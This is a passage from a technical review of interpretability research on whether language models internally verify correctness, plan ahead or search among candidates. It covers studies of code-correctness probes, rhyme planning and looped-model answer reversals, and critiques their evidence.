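An internal signal of correctness would be especially useful for code, because a system could use it to rank programs without running tests. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for such a signal in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

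One task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama gives a wrong program, which checks the odd positions instead, a higher probability than the correct one. For many such pairs, the researchers recorded the activations after the model processed each program, subtracted one program's activations from the other's, and extracted the main direction in which the differences varied. A new program's score is how far its activations extend in that direction.

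The test was to pick the correct program out of four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Picking with directions taken from the same benchmark as the test succeeded 41% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use real software libraries, picking the program the model gave the highest probability succeeded only about 5% of the time.

That 5% is suspiciously low. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models wrote the three wrong ones. The models evidently assigned higher probability to programs written by other language models, so the two groups must differ in style. The direction could reflect that difference as well as, or instead of, correctness.

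A second experiment avoids this problem by having each model rank ten of its own programs. On BigCodeBench, the direction taken from that benchmark did worse than a random choice for all four models. Mistral's top-ranked program, for example, was correct on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 3.5% for a random pick. The differences are three to eight tasks out of 367, which is too few to prove that the direction was harmful, but there is no sign that it helped. Directions from other data did slightly better, and results on the easier HumanEval problems were mixed. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether the signal reflects the program's logic or more superficial patterns.

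### How robust is the code signal?

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (August 2026), Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tried 576 combinations of models, data and ways to extract the direction, and found that none was best everywhere. With one set of prompts, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token was better.

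The source of the training pairs mattered even more. Directions from BigCodeBench's own tasks averaged 52% on that benchmark. Directions from another collection of programming problems averaged 35%, and directions from invented tasks averaged 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers then tried to isolate correctness by making one small change to each correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and keeping only the changed versions that failed the tests. The two programs in each pair therefore differed only in the bug. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction distinguished new programs from their altered copies 83.3% of the time. When used to choose among the benchmark's four candidates, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions from the original kind of pair. The drop on HumanEval was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

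Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that noticing a small bug in a familiar program is a different ability from judging an independent attempt. Style may also explain part of the drop. A direction trained on the original pairs can learn to tell reference solutions from programs written by language models, but one trained on the altered pairs can't, because a program and its altered copy share the same style. If the original directions relied on style, removing that cue would lower their score. Either way, the results are hard to reconcile with a single internal measure of whether code is correct.

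### Errors in the pattern of computation

A probe reads the activations at one point, but a mistake might be easier to detect from how the network computed the step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model.

Researchers replaced one block in each layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute that gives nearly the same output but uses only a few active features at a time. For each step the model wrote, they built a graph of how these features influenced one another and the output. They then trained a classifier to use properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the step was correct.

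*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to code, line by line, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives the AUC for both studies. The last column shows the best result for a classifier trained on a different task or programming language.

| What the model wrote | Graph classifier | Best simpler method | Classifier from another task or language |
|---|---|---|---|
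| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The graphs contain information that the simpler methods don't capture. Ordinary probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56 in the first study, much lower than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. However, the probes in the first study were tested on single steps from a non-reasoning model, while Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on answers from reasoning models.

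The classifiers were still not very practical. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the arithmetic classifier also flagged 37% of the correct ones, and the word-problem classifier flagged 80%.

The last column suggests that signs of error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on Java scored only 0.55 on Python, although He and colleagues describe the signs of error in code as universal. GPT-4o labelled each line of code without running the program, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's labels, including the wrong ones. He and colleagues also didn't compare the classifier with an ordinary probe.

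Both studies include a causal test, though on very few examples. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The graph showed an unusually active feature linked to multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected one other error by strengthening a feature. In the worked example in *CodeCircuit*, the model wrote a binary search with "high = mid", which can make the program loop forever. Turning off one feature changed this to "high = mid - 1".

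These interventions suggest that the features helped cause the mistakes, but they don't show that the model had judged its own step to be wrong. That judgement came from a classifier that researchers had trained with outside labels, and the feature they turned off in the arithmetic example was about multiplication, not errors.

### Would the circuit make the same mistakes?

Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce it. To test the circuit, they leave its activations unchanged and replace those in the rest of the network, for instance with averages. If the behaviour persists, they take this as evidence that the circuit explains it.

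Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, point out that this test can hide a large gap between how well a circuit matches the model on prompts the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. They studied a well-known task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Ann". When they replaced the rest of the network with averages, four kinds of circuit matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

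Because there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer. It had captured how the model produces correct answers but left out what causes its errors. When errors are rare, this omission barely lowers the overall agreement between the circuit and the model. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a circuit that matches 99.5% of its right answers and 15% of its errors still agrees with it 98.7% of the time.

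In a separate test, adding missing attention heads at selected positions raised the share of errors that one circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one experiment on completing a Python function's documentation, the usual gap between right answers and errors was reversed, and a circuit matched errors slightly more often. On some science questions, much of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that the model had been equally uncertain about.

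Zhang, Geng and colleagues didn't test any verification circuits, but their criticism applies especially to such circuits, because a verifier's usefulness depends on the mistakes it makes. Lee and colleagues' main test used only puzzles that the model had solved and correctly accepted. It showed that the model needs three heads to accept a correct solution, but not that those heads explain all of its verdicts.

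A fuller test would include the verdicts the model gets wrong. For example, if the mechanism only compares the written result with the target, it should accept a wrong expression whenever an arithmetic slip produces the target number. Researchers could collect such cases and check whether the proposed mechanism predicts them. The mechanism should also predict when the model rejects a correct solution without any interference.

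## Do models consider several candidates before they write?

The Countdown solver that Lee and colleagues studied internally checked expressions it had already written. A model might also form several candidates in its activations and write only the best one, in which case its text would not show the search.

Researchers have looked for evidence that models consider several candidates mainly by studying planning, which can mean three different abilities. Suppose a model has to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it".

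- It may represent a future word, such as "rabbit", before writing the words that lead up to it.
- It may hold alternatives, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the same time.
- It may compare the alternatives and reject one, perhaps because "habit" suits a line about a carrot less well.

A model is doing generate-and-verify only if it compares candidates and rejects some of them. There is good evidence that some language models represent future words, and some evidence that a few represent alternatives for those words. None of the main experiments shows a general-purpose language model rejecting an unwritten candidate because it evaluated that candidate as worse.

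Scoring possible next tokens doesn't count as such a judgement, because every language model does that for every token it writes.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line also dropped "like a", so the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it.

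Haiku therefore represented at least two alternatives for a future word. But it may have written "rabbit" simply because that word's features were more active. When the researchers injected features for "green", Haiku ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. If Haiku checked planned words against the rhyme, it should have rejected "green", unless the intervention was strong enough to override the check.

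Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, using the difference between its average activations for two rhymes. Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal among language models and starts at 1 billion parameters.

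The strength of the evidence for planning depends on which token the researchers steer at. Steering at the last word of the first line changes the sound the model has to rhyme with. The model could look up that sound when it reaches the end of its own line, without having planned anything. An effect from steering at the line break is better evidence of planning, because the line break has no sound of its own.

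Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. Probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position with those from a first line that ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

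| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break mattered much. In the other 13, at most 7% of the rhymes switched. Some of those models clearly encode the rhyme at the line break but don't rely on it there.

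In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried switched 57% of the rhymes. All these rates are imprecise because they come from five pairs of lines. Ma and Rui also counted rhymes rather than particular words, so Gemma may have stored the sound "-ight" without representing "light" or "night".

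### Working back from the planned word

A plan should also affect the words before the goal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested this in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line of a couplet changed the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new second line led up to that rhyme no better than the original second line did. The models seemed to write most of the second line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line as they approached the end.

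This fits Ma and Rui's results for Qwen but is harder to reconcile with those of Maar and colleagues. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All their models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. A shared topic might explain part of this, since a first line that ends in "fright" and a second line that leads up to "night" are probably both about something frightening.

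The evidence for planning is clearer over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", and it can only choose "an" reliably if it already represents "accountant". Of the five Qwen models tested, only the largest usually wrote "an" when it should. Turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In models that got the article wrong, strengthening those features often corrected it.

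Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning grows with model size, whereas Maar and colleagues found it in the smallest models they tested. Both studies tested whether an intervention could redirect a model, but Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the model chose the correct grammatical article unaided. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models had the relevant features but often failed to activate enough of them, so a model can partly form a plan without acting on it.

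### Competing plans in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for plans in Gemma-2-2B as it wrote short Python programs. They counted a feature as a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and made the later token disappear. They counted a feature as improvisation if it mattered only immediately before the token it promoted.

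The instruction-tuned version of the model planned on 13 of 60 problems it could solve and improvised on 11. The other 36 got neither label. The model also improvised when it completed the couplet about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word.

One problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a pyramid with a triangular base and n layers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on). The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Before the model wrote the first bracket, some of its features promoted the "2" in "n + 2". Suppressing them made the model write an incorrect program that calls itself and adds 1 each time.

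The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, had two competing plans for this problem, one leading to the "2" and the other to a minus sign. It followed the second and wrote 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 3 instead of 4 for n = 2. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

In this experiment, the model held two alternatives and followed the worse one. The researchers, rather than the model, rejected it. The instruction-tuned version followed only the correct plan, but the experiment doesn't show that it considered and rejected the other. Tuning may have stopped the wrong plan from forming, which would make the model a better generator in Newell and Simon's sense rather than a verifier.

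Competition between plans didn't explain every failure. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. On one problem it failed, which required sorting digits, the base model aimed for the word "max" and had no better alternative plan.

The test may also classify some activations as planning when they aren't. In the tetrahedral example, the earliest activations that passed were at the word "find", apparently from an instruction that began "Write a function to find". The model processes text from left to right, so activations at that word can't depend on which number the function should compute.

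### Information about a path not taken

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for signs that models consider alternatives. They trained small models to find a route between two points in a network. Every problem had two correct routes and one decoy, with no overlap between them. After the model had written one correct route, they checked whether its earlier activations contained information about the other.

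They compressed the activations into short codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For routes of four points, the activations had 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. For routes of six points, the ratio fell to 1.45 and the models' accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

The models therefore seem to hold some information about an alternative they don't write, although less on harder problems. The measure doesn't show whether they use it. Both routes were correct, so the models also had no reason to reject the unused one. They did distinguish correct routes from decoys, but not necessarily by proposing and testing each route.

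The task affected how far ahead the activations contained information about the model's choices. When a model generated strings from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level at ten tokens ahead. On four-point routes, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but the second point may also be easier to determine because it links directly to the goal.

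### What transformers learn when they have to search

A network might learn to search internally if its task requires it. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network received a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a route to the goal. The researchers designed the training problems so that simple shortcuts wouldn't work.

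A six-layer network learned to solve almost any such problem with up to 41 points. By changing its inputs and attention, the researchers found that the network builds up, for each point, a set of the points reachable from it. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer can add point 5 to the set for point 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so six layers could in principle expand a set from one point to 2⁶ = 64.

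This is the clearest internal search algorithm found in these experiments, but it isn't much like generate-and-verify. The network works out in parallel which points connect to which, then picks a step that leads to the goal, rather than proposing a route and then checking it. The analysis traced how the network assembles a successful route and didn't identify a step at which it rejects a dead end.

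The method was also hard to learn. For a network of a fixed size, the chance of learning the method fell towards zero as the problems grew. On problems with up to 31 points, larger networks didn't consistently need less training. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 or 14, but no more. Letting the networks write out their search made the task easier, but they still had trouble with larger problems.

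Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger is unlikely to produce reliable internal search under standard training. But they tested only very small networks and accept that much larger ones might behave differently. Other kinds of training might also help. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that explore a hidden tree by taking actions, but their search takes place over many interactions with the outside world rather than within the computation of a single token.

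### A model that changes its answer without writing

Saparov and colleagues mention another possibility, a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, whereas an ordinary model sends each token through its layers once. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, can run a block of four layers many times before it produces a token, so it can keep computing without writing anything.

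Huginn's developers varied the number of repeats during training, so its final layers can turn the activations after any repeat into a prediction. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) used this to track Huginn's top-ranked answer over 30 repeats on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions.

When asked what starfish are, Huginn first favoured "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three repeats, another later led for at least three, and the second option became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. In 72% of them, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, by a standard measure of text similarity.

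Huginn's predictions took 54% more repeats to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. (The paper also says that unrelated options reduce the number of repeats by 54%, but the correct figure would be about 35%.) When none of the options was right, its predictions stayed uncertain throughout.

Cui and Ye interpret all this as a search in which the model explores the options, settles on a superficially attractive one and then corrects itself. This is the strongest case for an internal search in a language model, because Huginn's own predictions shift from one candidate to another before the model writes anything.

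### Comparison or drift?

The same pattern could arise without any comparison. Suppose each option has a running score. "Fish" gains 2 points in the first repeat and nothing afterwards, while "echinoderm" gains half a point in every repeat. "Echinoderm" takes the lead on the fifth repeat, even though nothing in the network has marked "fish" as wrong. If superficial associations act quickly and more specific knowledge acts slowly, the model will often move away from the most similar wrong answer.

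The published figures show that the reversals aren't random. Because all the abandoned answers in the paper's breakdown were wrong, a random pick would be the most similar of the three wrong options 33% of the time (the paper says 25%), but the actual rate was 72%. A random switch away from a wrong answer would reach the right one a third of the time, and Huginn's reversals did so 52% of the time. Almost half of them still led to another wrong answer.

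Oddly, the breakdown includes no case of Huginn switching away from a right answer. The paper doesn't say whether this never happened or whether the analysis left such cases out. It reports that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, but the cases without one involved different questions, so the reversals may not have caused the difference.

Cui and Ye only read Huginn's predictions and didn't intervene on its activations. It would be useful to suppress "echinoderm" and see whether "fish" still becomes less likely. If it did, that would suggest that the network had computed evidence against "fish" itself. If "fish" stayed ahead, simple competition between the options would be a better explanation. In either case, Huginn would only have been choosing among candidates that the question supplied.

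Other studies of Huginn give less reason to expect a search. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of structured reasoning across its repeats on arithmetic. On grade-school word problems, letting the model write out its working helped far more than adding repeats. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" was readable from its activations by the second or third repeat and stayed readable through all 16, so on an easy question the extra repeats seem to preserve an answer rather than test it.

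### Is reasoning mainly internal?

A model could reason largely in its activations even if it doesn't search there. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that models reason this way. Wang's reasons are that written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer, that activations can reveal whether an answer is correct before the text does, and that changing activations can improve reasoning without a written chain of thought.

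A chain of thought might help because of the model's activations, the meaning of the text, or the extra computation. To compare these explanations, Wang tested methods that changed each of the three, with a similar total compute budget.

| Task | Best kind of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | Changing activations | 1.9 points |
| Questions that required a written search plan | Changing the text | 2.3 points |
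| Competition math | Adding computation | 3.4 points |
| Writing code | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

On grade-school math, disrupting the relevant activations while leaving the text intact did more harm than disrupting the text and leaving the activations intact. This is good evidence that the activations matter, but not that they contain several candidates, because a calculation that goes straight to the answer would also depend on them. On competition math, which Wang classes as search-heavy, methods such as sampling several answers and voting, or running a shallow search outside the model, did best.

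*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) describes a model that reasons in activations and uses a separate part to turn them into text. In several tests, it found a correct answer to more problems than other models that reason in activations when many samples were drawn, but its first answer was often less accurate. The paper suggests using the model to generate candidates for such a search but does not settle how to choose among them.
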